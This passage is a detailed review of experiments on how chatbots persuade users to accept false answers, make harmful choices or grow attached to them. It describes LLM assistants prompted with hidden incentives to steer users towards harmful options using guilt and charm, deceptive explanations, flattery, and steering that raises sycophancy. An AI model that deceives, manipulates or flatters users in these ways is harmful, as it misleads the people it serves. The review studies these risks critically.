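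As in the periscope experiment, the feedback was also faster and clearer than most users get. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice about a pension may wait twenty years for the result and still not know whether the advice was to blame. Even this feedback had limited effect. After watching the adviser fail four times, unsure participants rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still adopted its next answer.

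### True claims against false ones

To test whether people can tell true claims from false ones independently of the adviser's record, the researchers pooled the first conversations, when there was no record yet, with those final conversations in which the adviser's answer could be either true or false. Among people who initially disagreed with the LLM, it persuaded 81% when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. In signal detection terms, people barely distinguished good advice from bad (d′ of about 0.3) and accepted most of what they heard (c of about −0.7).

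The adviser's advantage from telling the truth grew with people's confidence in their original answer. In a model the researchers fitted to the data, it was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and about 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Nearly all of this increase came from people whose original answer was right, because they became harder to mislead as their confidence rose. But the model still predicts that 60% of people who were 90% confident in a correct answer would be misled into abandoning it. Confidence is also a poor guide to when to resist advice, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

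Conversation seems to make people more willing to accept advice and better at judging it. In the third experiment, about half the participants got a one-line hint stating which answer was correct instead of a conversation. On the fifth question, hints changed 17% of minds, compared with 42% for conversations. On the first four questions, people without feedback could not tell true hints from false ones. When they disagreed with a hint, they gave in to 25% of the true ones and 32% of the false ones. In conversation, the figures were 81% and 48%. People can notice mistakes in an argument, which a bare hint doesn't provide.

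Some of this apparent skill came from the LLM's failures. GPT-4.5, used in the first three experiments, occasionally conceded that the participant was right, almost always when it was defending a falsehood. When it had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its day-ten size on day five, it conceded in 54% of conversations. Excluding such concessions from the pooled data left the overall advantage of true claims just short of statistical significance, though the effect of confidence remained. The advantage also varied between experiments. On participants' first question, it was large in the first two experiments (84% against 57%) but negligible in conversations without feedback in the third (65% against 59%).

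People who noticed false claims were no more wary afterwards. Without feedback, participants rejected about half the false answers they disagreed with on the first four questions. On the fifth, they followed the same adviser as readily as people whose adviser had been right throughout. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

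### When a falsehood comes with reasons

A chatbot can mislead people without any back-and-forth if it gives a reason for its claim. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people to rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements on a scale from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). Participants then saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their rating. Some saw only a label, such as "This is FALSE", and others saw the label with an explanation written by GPT-3. About half the verdicts were wrong.

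A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72, in each case a little under half the label's effect. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports the same pattern in the version published in 2026, which covered only headlines and nearly 600 people.

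Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, and suggest this is because falsehoods are more novel or emotional. A simpler reason may be that people tended to start on the correct side of the scale, so honest explanations mostly agreed with them and had less room to change their ratings. The researchers had not planned to compare deceptive and honest explanations, so this result is weaker evidence than the effect of adding an explanation to a wrong label.

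The quality of the reasoning mattered somewhat. Explanations that didn't logically support the verdict were about 0.35 points less effective at making people believe false headlines, though they worked about as well as valid ones at making people doubt true headlines. Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people logic would help. It would help only with bad arguments, however, and a valid argument from a false premise is no less deceptive. To reject it, a reader has to know the facts. One of the study's own examples illustrates how easily this goes wrong. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and the explanation that the box is bright orange as a deception, but flight recorders really are orange. (The main results concern headlines, so this mistake does not affect them.)

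### Assistants with hidden aims

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing harmful advice than studies that use false answers to quiz questions, which harm nobody. In it, 233 people consulted a GPT-4o assistant about hypothetical decisions. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss drug, and others chose how to handle a personal problem, such as a quarrel with a friend. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products included one that probably didn't exist and one whose low price hid a subscription.

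Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with an AI assistant. One version of the assistant was neutral and tried to help. A second, manipulative version had a hidden incentive in its instructions, which said it would earn 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third version had the same incentive and a list of manipulation tactics, including charm and guilt trips.

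In the personal decisions, 42.3% of choices shifted to a harmful option with the manipulative assistant, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the financial decisions. The shares are 62.3% and 35.8% in the abstract but 61.4% and 28.3% in the results section, so manipulation added either 27 or 33 percentage points. In both versions, the rate of bad choices was surprisingly high even with the neutral assistant, which was meant to help, so some of the bad decisions made with the manipulative assistant would have happened anyway. The researchers think the high rate with the neutral assistant may reflect biases in the model.

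The list of tactics made almost no difference to these rates. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, but this slightly overstates the result. They had also told the plain manipulative assistant to consider the user's emotions and personality-related weaknesses, so it could have used charm or guilt without a list. Participants also made imaginary choices for an invented user whose needs the researchers had written down, and people may be more careful with their own money.

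A much larger Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), consisted of nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly arguing for one side, or read one-sided information on flip cards. They could then act on their opinion in ways they believed had real consequences, such as signing a petition or staking part of a bonus on their chosen investment.

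The researchers instructed one version of the model to use manipulative tactics. They gave the other the same hidden aim but told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. An automated check of the policy conversations found tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of the first version's responses and 8.8% of the second's. On policy, the two versions were about equally effective, and both were more effective than the flip cards at changing beliefs and getting people to agree to sign a petition. Both were also more effective than the cards on investments, including at persuading people to stake money. There, the manipulative version did better than the other only at strengthening opinions that people already leaned towards. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded.

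The results for health were different. The version without instructions to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening people's opinions about supplements, and the manipulative version's clear success was in reversing them. In the company's announcement of the study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) notes that the model was least effective on health and cautions that behavior in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behavior outside it. Results from India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so a single figure for how easily people can be manipulated would mean little.

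The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows what an LLM adds to biased information. It does not show how many people formed false beliefs or acted against their interests, because Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds and supplements, and neither option in a pair was clearly the wrong choice. Sabour and colleagues' experiment is smaller but comes closer to measuring susceptibility, because they designed three of its four options to be harmful.

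### Whether people notice

Manipulation is more dangerous if its targets don't notice it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) claim that their participants didn't. They had 53 people in Hong Kong rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale and then talk with a chatbot. In half the conversations, the chatbot argued for a more lenient view of an act if the person's rating was above the midpoint and for a stricter one if it was below. In the other half, a control chatbot talked about something unrelated to morality.

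When the chatbot argued for strictness, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and they were 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, they fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Ratings in the control discussions did not change. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat them, but the researchers report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. They also say the effect grew over the two weeks, although the ratings after two weeks did not differ significantly from those right after the conversation.

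The evidence that participants didn't notice the chatbot was arguing for a position is weak. Teng and colleagues inferred this because participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing. But someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for a position and still like it, and the researchers did not ask participants what they thought it was trying to do. The study also measured moral opinions, so it shows that a short conversation can have a lasting influence but does not show that anyone came to believe something false.

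Sabour and colleagues have slightly better evidence. They didn't ask about ulterior motives either, but some participants mentioned them unprompted. In the financial decisions, 13.2% of participants with the plain manipulative assistant did so, compared with 28.9% of those whose assistant had a list of tactics. In the personal decisions, it was under 10% for both. Others may have been suspicious without saying so. Between 76% and 87% of participants, depending on the assistant and the type of decision, also called the manipulative assistants helpful, so any suspicion was usually mild.

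People who know that an adviser is giving wrong answers may still misjudge why. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants with the always-wrong adviser thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as to have been instructed to mislead them (5.9). A user who assumes honest error might double-check answers to hard questions but trust answers to easy ones, which would not protect them from a system that lies deliberately about either.

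### What helps persuasion and what helps people resist

Jones and colleagues had an LLM label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations from their experiments. When the LLM adviser flattered the participant, its odds of success were about 1.5 times as high. But it could have been praising people who were already being persuaded, so the researchers also looked at the adviser's opening message alone and accounted for how the participant had begun the conversation. In that analysis, flattery was the only tactic that still predicted success, with odds about 2.5 times as high.

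This is a correlation, and the researchers say that showing flattery was the cause would require an experiment with random assignment. It also seems to conflict with Lee's older finding that flattery can make people suspicious of a computer. Flattery is unlikely to be the main source of the LLMs' success. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in the fourth experiment, flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5, and was still highly persuasive. Personal remarks, such as questions about the participant's life, did not reliably predict success after the researchers corrected for the number of tactics they had tested.

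Of the participants' traits, need for cognition (a liking for effortful thought) protected them best. People one standard deviation above average on this trait were about 4 percentage points less likely to give in to the adviser, a small effect compared with the 46-point difference that an adviser's record made in the third experiment when people had feedback. People who said they had expertise in a subject initially answered more of its questions correctly but were no better at resisting the adviser.

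Danry and colleagues found similar results for knowledge but less encouraging ones for careful thinking. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false one when it came with a deceptive explanation. Scores on a test of cognitive reflection, the ability to resist the first answer that comes to mind, did not predict who would be misled. That test measures how well people think carefully, while the other study measured how much they enjoy it. Danry and colleagues' participants also had no adviser to question.

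### Persuasion without passing for a person

Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions. Counting all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start, people ended up with the LLM's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. If LLMs owed their success to seeming human, real people should have been at least as persuasive.

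The researchers told participants only that they would talk to "an advisor", yet 94% of those who got the LLM correctly identified it as an AI system, and the LLM was still persuasive. Those who got a human were about evenly split on whether their advisor was an AI system, and their guess made no significant difference to whether the advisor persuaded them (51% of those who thought it was an AI system were persuaded, compared with 47% of those who didn't). Only nine people mistook the LLM for a human, too few to show whether the mistake affected persuasion.

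The human advisers were ordinary people who often didn't know the subject. Even when they had to defend a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. They were also poor at deception. On the fifth question, they succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, compared with 78% and 63% for the LLM. The experiment was too small to establish that the gap between true and false answers differed between humans and the LLM. The human advisers did worst with falsehoods that contradicted their own original answers. LLMs appear to be better than people at arguing for answers they would not otherwise give.

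*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well LLMs and people could change British participants' views on political issues. Several of the researchers were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The study measured agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, so it tested persuasion, not deception. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points on average after about eight hours of paid preparation, and the LLMs moved it 4.6 points more.

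The researchers then limited an LLM to the debaters' pace. Normally it answered almost instantly, with 294 words on average. Under the limit, it took about a minute and a half to write about 51 words, roughly matching the debaters. It lost its advantage and did no better than debaters who had spent another eight hours training against the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that LLMs outperform debaters mainly by supplying more information faster. The limit made the LLM more human-like in the speed and length of its writing, and it became less persuasive.

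That result does not rule out an effect of human-likeness. The limited LLM had less room for facts, which could have outweighed any benefit from its more human pace. The other comparisons also changed several things at once. A conversation is longer than a one-line hint, responds to objections that a flip card cannot answer, usually sounds confident, and feels more like dealing with a person. Any of these differences could explain why it persuades more people, and none of these experiments varied human-likeness separately.

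## Experiments that vary human-likeness and measure users' decisions

Other experiments have changed a system's manner, persona, voice or body and recorded what people decided. Human-likeness usually made little or no difference. Most of these experiments concern donations or opinions, and only a few included wrong advice, so most are indirect evidence about deception.

### The same wrong answers in a warmer tone

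The ideal experiment would vary only a chatbot's manner and keep its claims the same. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) came close in *The Decision to Verify*. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 showed each participant an answer to every question, three right and three wrong. Some participants got neutral answers, while others got the same answers rewritten in a warm style, with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis, and an offer at the end to explore the subject further. Everyone was free to question the chatbot or look for information elsewhere.

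Participants had about twice the odds of choosing the chatbot's wrong answer when the chatbot was warm. Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one, with a margin of error from 52% to 80%.

Yazan and colleagues treat this as evidence that warmth makes people rely on incorrect answers. But the odds of accepting a correct answer also rose by a factor of 1.9, though this increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth seems to have lowered people's threshold for accepting advice without making them worse at telling good advice from bad. Even the lower threshold is uncertain, because warmth had no significant effect when the researchers analyzed all the answers together (p = 0.077). They also adjusted their estimates for ratings that participants gave after answering, such as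 how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. Warmth could have influenced those ratings, so the adjustment may have distorted the estimated effect of warmth.

When the chatbot was wrong, participants using the warm version did not answer significantly fewer questions correctly. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick one of the other two wrong ones. Warmth may partly have moved people from those wrong answers to the chatbot's. Such a shift would matter more in fraud than in a quiz, because a fraudster needs the victim to make one particular mistake.

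The warm chatbot also did not detectably discourage people from looking things up. A browser extension recorded which pages participants visited. Whether they checked depended mostly on the person, with 82 participants consulting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never doing so. If warmth increased agreement, it probably did so in some other way.

### A warm assistant against the experts

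The same three researchers got a rather different result in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). They told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4 that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but some versions added greetings, praise and emojis, and some explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's work or hobbies.

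The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Warmth alone and personal analogies alone each reduced the shift away from the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point confidence scale, while an assistant with both features was about as persuasive as the plain one. The features had no detectable effect on the decision itself. In every version, between 54% and 60% of the people who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, whereas only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it then approved it.

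Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and emojis made the assistant seem less competent or revealed that it was trying to persuade. They also suggest that warmth has more influence when people are uncertain about a fact, which would explain why it increased agreement in the quiz. These explanations are possible, but the two effects of warmth were barely statistically significant and went in opposite directions, so chance could explain the contradiction as easily as a difference between the tasks.

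The flood experiment shows that an assistant without any added warmth can get more than half of the people who first sided with the experts to change their decision. It cannot show whether anyone was misled, because the researchers made up both the project and the opinions about it, and neither side was right.

### Giving more to a chatbot one trusts less

Donation experiments record a more concrete choice. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had a GPT-4o-based chatbot called Alex ask 360 people in the EU and the UK to support a fictional wildlife charity. Alex had eight personalities, each either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. After a three-minute conversation, participants decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

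Donations did not differ significantly between the eight personalities. Pessimistic chatbots tended to receive more than optimistic ones, but the difference fell just short of significance and explained only about 1% of the variation in donations. The paper's discussion section overstates this when it says at one point that people donated "significantly more". An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers doesn't help much, because the paper describes its result inconsistently. One passage says a chatbot's optimism affected only trust, while others say it increased donations.

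The more interesting result concerns trust. Participants rated the pessimistic chatbots 0.22 points lower for trust and 0.37 points lower for competence. Across all participants, those who trusted their chatbot more also gave more. Each extra point of trust went with another €0.97, and each extra point of competence with another €0.92. If trust and competence caused those differences in giving, pessimism should have reduced the average donation by about

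0.22 × €0.97 + 0.37 × €0.92 = €0.55.

Instead, the pessimistic chatbots received at least as much as the optimistic ones.

One explanation is that trust does increase giving, but pessimism also increased it in another way, such as through guilt or urgency, which made up for the lost trust. Another is that giving increases trust. Participants answered the questions about trust after they had donated, and someone who has just given €8 to a chatbot's charity has a reason to say the chatbot seemed trustworthy. Either way, a change in trust is a poor guide to a change in behavior. A company that tested these chatbots only by asking users how much they trusted them would have concluded that the pessimistic ones had less influence.

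Genç and colleagues suggest that people donated to feel better, since the pessimistic chatbots left them in a worse mood. Participants in a better mood had donated more, which seems to contradict this, but they reported their mood after donating, so the donation may have cheered them up.

All eight versions of Alex had a human name and talked like a person, so the experiment compares different human-like personalities and does not show what happens when a chatbot becomes more human-like overall. An earlier and much smaller experiment, reported in *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues, 2024), did test that. In it, 76 students chatted with an animal charity's "chatbot", but a researcher in another room was typing its scripted lines. For some students, it had a robot picture and introduced itself as Benji, who loved animals and had worked for the charity for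 two years. For others, it just said hello. It then asked for money using either statistics or the story of a rescued cat that had lost a leg.

Students did not donate more when the chatbot was Benji than when it had no persona. But 82% of the students gave the whole $10 that they stood to win in a raffle, so donations could hardly have been higher. The persona's effect on what students thought of the chatbot depended on the type of appeal, though its effect on donations did not. Students liked the chatbot less as Benji when it used statistics, but the persona made no significant difference when it told the story about the cat. The researchers' explanation is that people expect machines to deal in facts, so a machine-like chatbot suits a factual appeal. That is plausible, but each of the four groups had only around 19 students, so the experiment needs repeating.

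It is also doubtful that the persona made the chatbot seem more human, since students did not rate Benji as significantly more natural or lifelike. Novozhilova and colleagues report an effect on "mindless" anthropomorphism, which they measured with words such as "likable" and "friendly", but it was not significant for either type of appeal on its own. Other donation experiments they cite had conflicting results. In one, people were more willing to give to AI agents that looked human, and in another, human-like language made them less willing.

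### Robots that disagreed at random

Two robot experiments published in 2024 measured something closer to susceptibility, because the robot's advice was worthless. They predate the current generation of chatbots, and the robots' remarks were scripted. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people play a drone operator, after reminding them that mistakes could kill children. Participants briefly saw eight aerial images, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to remember which it had been. A robot gave its opinion, and participants chose again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

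In Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment, with 135 people, a robot introduced itself as fallible, but participants weren't told that it agreed or disagreed with them at random. Their initial answers were right 72% of the time, so the robot was wrong in about 72% of its disagreements. Participants changed their answer in 58.3% of the cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell to 54%. It made no difference whether the robot was a life-sized machine in the room or a projection on a screen. Holbrook and colleagues cite an older study in which people followed odd requests, such as throwing books in the trash, more often when the robot was physically present, but they add that this advantage of physical robots has not replicated consistently.

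The second experiment, with 423 people online, varied how human the robot seemed:

- A humanoid with facial expressions and gestures commented aloud on the participant's choices. People changed their answer in 67.9% of disagreements.
- A machine with a camera and no face made the same spoken comments. They changed it in 68.9%.
- The same machine explained the task aloud but then only displayed its verdicts in a text box. They changed it in 65.1%.

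The two talkative robots had more influence than the quiet one, by a statistically significant three or four percentage points. The face and body added nothing, so the effect seems to come from speech and from the robot's reactions to what people did. The effect is tiny compared with people's general tendency to give in. Across all three robots, people gave way in two-thirds of disagreements, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 65% to 41%, which is below chance.

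This result is only weak evidence that human-likeness hardly matters, because the robots differed little in how human they seemed. Participants rated the humanoid only 0.3 points more human-like than the quiet machine on a five-point scale. Perceived intelligence was a better predictor of how often participants reversed their answers. Those who thought the robot intelligent did so more often, and the humanoid did not seem more intelligent than the others. As in the experiments on trust, participants seem to have been influenced more by how capable the robot looked than by how human it looked.

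Participants also never learned the right answers, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. They were only about 55% confident in their own first choices and thought the robot was better at the task. Deferring to it made sense given that belief, but the belief was wrong, and they held it about the machine with a text box as well as the humanoid.

### Spoken avatars against typed text

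*Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a registered experiment with 576 Americans, provides the clearest sign that presentation can change a decision. Some participants spoke about sustainability with an animated character: a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actress Emma Watson or an unknown human. Others typed to a text chatbot, and the rest talked to nobody. People who had spoken with any of the four characters then chose sustainable products more often than people in either of the other groups.

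The whale did about as well as the human characters, so a human appearance was evidently not necessary for the effect. However, with roughly 96 people in each group, the experiment could have missed differences between characters smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. The effect may have come from speech, from a moving figure holding people's attention, or from people hearing more of the message when they talk than when they type. The researchers changed voice and body together, so their results cannot distinguish these possibilities. Also, nobody was trying to mislead participants about the products.

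Voice does not always have such effects. *Future You* (2025) let people talk to an AI version of their older selves by text, by voice or through an avatar, and all three formats increased their hope by similar amounts. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) cites a four-week randomized trial in which voice and text chatbots did not differ significantly in their effects on loneliness or on how much people socialized. None of these outcomes is a decision about whether to believe something, so the results provide little evidence about deception in either direction.

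### The experiments side by side

The table lists the main experiments that varied how human-like a system was, or what kind of person it resembled, and recorded users' choices. It includes Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' trust game because sending points to a chatbot is also a choice.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Decision | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues, quiz | Warm or neutral wording of the same answers | Whether to choose the chatbot's answer | 199 | More agreement with wrong answers, no significant loss of accuracy |
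| Yazan and colleagues, flood budget | Warmth and personal analogies | Whether to approve a budget | 407 | No detectable effect on decisions |
| Genç and colleagues | Eight chatbot personalities | How much of €10 to donate | 360 | No significant difference, slightly more for pessimists |
| Novozhilova and colleagues | Name, picture and life story; type of appeal | How much of a $10 prize to donate | 76 | No effect of the persona, most gave everything |
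| Holbrook and colleagues, first experiment | Robot in the room or on a screen | Whether to change a judgment and fire | 135 | No difference |
| Holbrook and colleagues, second experiment | Human-like body and spoken reactions | Whether to change a judgment and fire | 423 | Judgments changed 3 to 4 points more often with spoken reactions |
| *Whale You Go Green?* | Spoken avatars, typed chatbot or nothing | Which products to choose | 576 | More sustainable choices with avatars, no difference between them |
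| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Human-like presentation and sociability | How many points to send | 2,400 | No difference |

Only the quiz and the robot experiments included wrong advice on questions that had a right answer. Both found that a human-like manner had some effect on whether people accepted that advice. The effect was small but clear for the robots, and larger but much less certain for the chatbot.

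### Separating manner from message

It is hard to make a chatbot more human-like without changing something else. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, distinguish what an agent says from how it says it, and note that both affect persuasion. With a scripted robot, researchers can hold one constant and vary the other. An LLM's exact wording is unpredictable, so researchers can only give it instructions and check its output.

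Genç and colleagues found that their instructions had changed more than the chatbots' tone. They had instructed the rational chatbots to use more articles and prepositions, which are supposed to signal structured thinking. These chatbots did not, but they did use more numbers. The pessimistic chatbots were instructed never to mention hope and to dwell on loss and death, while the optimistic ones told success stories. Appeals about dying animals and about rescued ones contain different information, which could account for any difference in donations. In a separate test with 193 people, fewer than a quarter of those who met an optimistic, submissive chatbot recognized it as submissive, so some of the eight personalities did not come across to most users as intended.

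Yazan and colleagues controlled the content more tightly, but their warm versions also included flattery, such as "Amazing question!", so the effect could come from either the flattery or the friendliness. Warmth and personal analogies also made the flood assistant's answers easier to read, and the analogies added about 21 words. After the researchers controlled for length and readability, neither feature on its own still had a significant effect on persuasion. That doesn't prove that length or readability was responsible, because both changed along with the features. A better test would add a version with the praise but no emojis, and a neutral version padded to the same length.

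Experiments often vary several human-like features at once. In Reani and colleagues' financial experiment, the human-like writing style combined a friendly tone, small talk and dots on the screen while the adviser was "thinking". Such a design can show that the features together affect users' decisions, which may be all a regulator needs to know about a particular product, but it can't show which feature to remove.

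As in the experiments on trust, the plain versions were not very machine-like. Participants rated the neutral chatbot's warmth above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, at 4.8 in the quiz and 4.5 in the flood experiment.

Some studies avoid the problem by examining which users are affected instead of changing the chatbot. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) had assistants write in African American English, queer slang or standard American English, and measured how much people relied on them. Participants' general tendency to see human traits in animals and objects had practically no correlation with their reliance (between −0.04 and 0.02). This counts against the idea that people who readily anthropomorphize are the easiest to influence, although the researchers note that a short question-and-answer task gave participants little opportunity to anthropomorphize the assistants. According to *Humanizing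 Machines* (2025), earlier work found that "I" and emotional words make an LLM's output seem more credible and less risky, but those findings concern users' ratings, not their decisions.

### Short conversations and harmless choices

Small samples weaken several of the null results. With 76 students, Novozhilova and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 0.64 standard deviations or more, which is larger than almost any effect in this field. Because nearly all the students were generous, the study was even less sensitive than that figure suggests. Genç and colleagues had 360 people but only about 45 for each personality. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' trust game, with 2,400 people, is the exception.

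All of these decisions also followed brief contact with an unfamiliar system. Genç and colleagues acknowledge this and call for longer and repeated conversations. The stakes were low because the missiles were imaginary and the money was either virtual or a possible raffle prize.

The main limitation of Genç and colleagues' experiment is that it measured donations, which don't show whether participants were deceived. Someone may donate because she cares about animals, whatever she thinks of the chatbot, and be glad of it afterwards. Participants were still deciding on the basis of falsehoods, because the charity did not exist and the researchers had instructed every version of the chatbot, Alex, to make up realistic data and stories. The researchers could have tested whether some personalities made these falsehoods easier to accept by asking participants at the end whether they believed Alex's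 statistics and whether they thought Alex had really seen what it described.

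## Emotional attachment and its effect on users' judgement

Most of the experiments on users' decisions gave people only a few minutes with a chatbot, which is too short for anyone to grow fond of it. Many critics worry more about what happens over weeks or months. In their account, a chatbot expresses care, so the user confides in it and becomes attached. Attachment here means an emotional bond, which shows for instance in distress at separation. The user then fears losing the chatbot and does what it asks:

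expressed care → self-disclosure → attachment → fear of loss → compliance

A chatbot might ask a lonely man about his divorce, talk with him every evening for a month, and then tell him it will forget him unless he buys a premium subscription. Romance fraudsters used much the same steps long before chatbots existed. Experiments now provide good evidence that a chatbot's manner can increase attachment. The evidence that attachment makes people believe falsehoods is much weaker and is correlational.

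### Steering a model towards friendship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful test of the early steps. The researchers wanted to vary how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user, as a drug trial varies the dose. Relationship-seeking meant behavior such as joking, expressing emotions, claiming to have had experiences, confiding in the user and taking an interest in them.

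Written instructions are unreliable for this purpose because a user can undo them by asking the model to talk differently. The researchers instead used a steering vector, which is a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity to push its behavior in one direction. Each layer of an LLM represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, *h*. Adding the steering vector *v*, scaled by a multiplier λ, turns this into

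h + λv

Suppose the lists had only three numbers, with *h* = (0.2, −1.0, 0.5) and *v* = (0.4, 0.1, −0.2). A multiplier of 0.5 would change the activity to (0.4, −0.95, 0.4), and a multiplier of −1 would change it to (−0.2, −1.1, 0.7). In the experiment, positive multipliers made the model more relationship-seeking, negative ones made it colder and more formal, and zero left it unchanged.

To find the right vector, the researchers used about 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship and the other avoided it. Training adjusted the vector to increase this quantity:

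gain = ln(p′(seeking) / p(seeking)) − ln(p′(avoiding) / p(avoiding))

Here p is the probability of a reply without the vector, and p′ is its probability with the vector. If the vector tripled the probability of the relationship-seeking reply and halved that of the other, the gain would be ln 3 − ln 0.5 ≈ 1.79. Subtracting the vector had to have the opposite effect. The model's connection strengths stayed the same throughout.

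Kirk and colleagues applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, Meta's LLM. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the model as more relationship-seeking at higher multipliers and about equally coherent at every level. The steering was also hard to undo. When simulated users asked for a different style, strongly steered models changed by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while models that relied on instructions changed by about four points.

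However, the vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its manner, making it more likely to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Raising the multiplier from −1.5 to 1.5 increased the model's score on a sycophancy test from 36.9% to 88.6%. The main trial stayed between −1 and 1, but participants may still have bonded with the model partly because it agreed with them more.

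### A month of daily conversations

For the main trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults, who were to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly chose which of five multipliers each person got, whether the person would discuss personal matters or debate UK policy, and whether the model would remember earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions about a month later.

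Relationship-seeking models raised separation distress by 6.04 points on a 100-point scale compared with relationship-avoiding ones. The researchers measured this by asking people each week whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. The table shows the effects on other ratings and the effects of discussing personal matters.

| Rating (0–100) | Relationship-seeking instead of relationship-avoiding model | Personal instead of political topics |
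|---|---|---|
| Sees the model as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 | +5.72 |
| Feels that the model understands them | +10.34 | +3.52 |
| Relies on the model | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Feels comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 | +6.66 |
| Expects to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 | +7.50 |

The model's manner had a large effect on how people saw the relationship but a small effect on how much they relied on the model. Reliance is the rating closest to judgment, because it includes whether people had used the model's information or acted on its advice. The topic affected reliance about three times as much as the manner did. This may be partly because conversations about sleeping badly produce advice people can follow, while policy debates rarely do. The researchers did not record whether the advice was good, so greater reliance was not necessarily a mistake.

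The results also cast some doubt on the idea that a model's expressions of care lead people to disclose more about themselves. People's comfort in sharing personal thoughts averaged 68.2 out of 100 across all the models, so they were fairly willing to confide even in a cold one. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

More warmth did not always produce more attachment. The effects peaked at a multiplier of 0.5, and people liked the most relationship-seeking model less than the moderate one. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models from various companies and estimated that the median model released in 2025 corresponds to a multiplier of 0.28. They describe this as close to the multiplier with the greatest effect, but 0.28 is only slightly nearer to 0.5 than to zero.

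The appeal of the relationship-seeking models faded over the month. In the first session, participants found them 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Separation distress rose, though, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can want something more while enjoying it less. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, and estimate that one more person will develop it for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, an increase of about 4 percentage points. The estimate rises to one more person in every 11 when people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking model are compared with those who debated politics with a relationship-avoiding one.

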